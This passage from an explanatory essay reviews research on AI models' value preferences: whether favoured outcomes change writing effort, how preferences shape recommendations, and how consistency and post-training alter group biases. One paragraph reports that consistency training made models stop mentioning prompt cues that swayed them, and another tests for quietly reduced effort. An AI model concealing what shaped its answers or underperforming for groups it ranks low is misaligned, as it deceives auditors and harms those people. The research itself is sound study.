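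Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. With seven models and four kinds of writing, each change had 28 chances to show an effect:

| Difference between the prompts | How often the piece expected to be better won | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
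| Strong urging to do well | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

These percentages leave out ties, which made up more than half of the comparisons in the first row. The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect even when the gap in utility was large. The models did not produce better work to save 1,000 people than for a competition with no prize specified. Letting them reason before writing an essay made no difference either.

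The prize did affect the models' writing when it was something harmful. Their pieces then won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written for no stated prize, even with outright refusals excluded. Developers train models not to help with harmful causes, so this may reflect a learned reluctance to assist more than a calculation about outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a questionnaire are not evidence of desires that motivate a model elsewhere. This lessens the worry that a model would quietly put less effort into helping people it ranks low. But the experiment doesn't isolate partiality. A preferred outcome could involve more people as well as a different group, so the models also didn't write better to save more lives. Their effort might well be unbiased only because the stakes don't affect it.

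Effort is only one way to favour someone. The relief agency's staff could write equally careful reports about both towns and still send all the medicine to A. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments too, a model's choice determined what it did next, though no lives were at stake. A bias in a model's choices therefore seems most likely to matter when someone asks the model to choose or recommend, as a hospital might when it has too few beds.

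### Training for consistency

A direct test of coherence pressure would start with a model whose rates between groups conflict. Researchers would measure those rates before and after training the model to make the same choice whatever the wording, group name or surrounding job, without telling it to treat people equally. No published study appears to have done this for the value of lives, but several have trained models for other kinds of consistency.

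The closest study may be *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026). A model may give answers that suit different countries depending on the language of the question, and the paper's method trains it to prefer a consensus answer. The paper reports how often models select each country under this and other methods, which is the right kind of measurement. A consensus could spread one country's customs to every language if most of the original answers already favoured that country. But selecting a country's customs is very different from giving priority to its patients.

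*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a model on pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user is male or female, and rewards it for answering both versions with similar amounts of information. This reward builds equal treatment into the training goal, much as adding anonymity builds it into Harsanyi's premises, so the results can't show what consistency would do by itself.

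In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), "bias" means being swayed by a cue in the prompt that points to one answer. The control models were trained on the same kind of unbiased material without any pressure to be consistent. Models trained for consistency were swayed less than the controls by the cue they had trained on, so the pressure itself had an effect. But one of the two training methods also made models much less likely to mention a cue in their reasoning when it changed their answer. If the same happened with a bias between groups, consistency training could leave part of the bias in place and remove the evidence an auditor would look for.

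Ordinary training can also widen an imbalance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group's majority view. On questions the training had covered, models that answered directly sided with the group with more examples even more often than its share of the examples. Reasoning brought their answers close to that share, so they still reproduced the imbalance in the data.

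Liu and colleagues found amplification even when they used the probabilities of all the answers. It therefore does not arise only from a model always giving its most likely answer, which could turn a 70% majority into 100%. These results concern whose opinions a model repeats, not whose lives it would save, though a similar process could affect any lopsided pattern in training data.

How easily developers could undo the imbalance depended on the training method. A second round of imitating examples brought a model back to equal agreement with both parties if the new examples were roughly balanced, whatever its earlier leaning. Training it to prefer one answer over another left it close to its earlier leaning when the examples were balanced, and undoing a strong leaning took a clear majority of examples from the other side. In one comparison, an attempt to override the models' answers changed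 10% of answers from models that had been neutral before they came to lean Republican, but only 2% from models that had leaned Republican since the first round of training.
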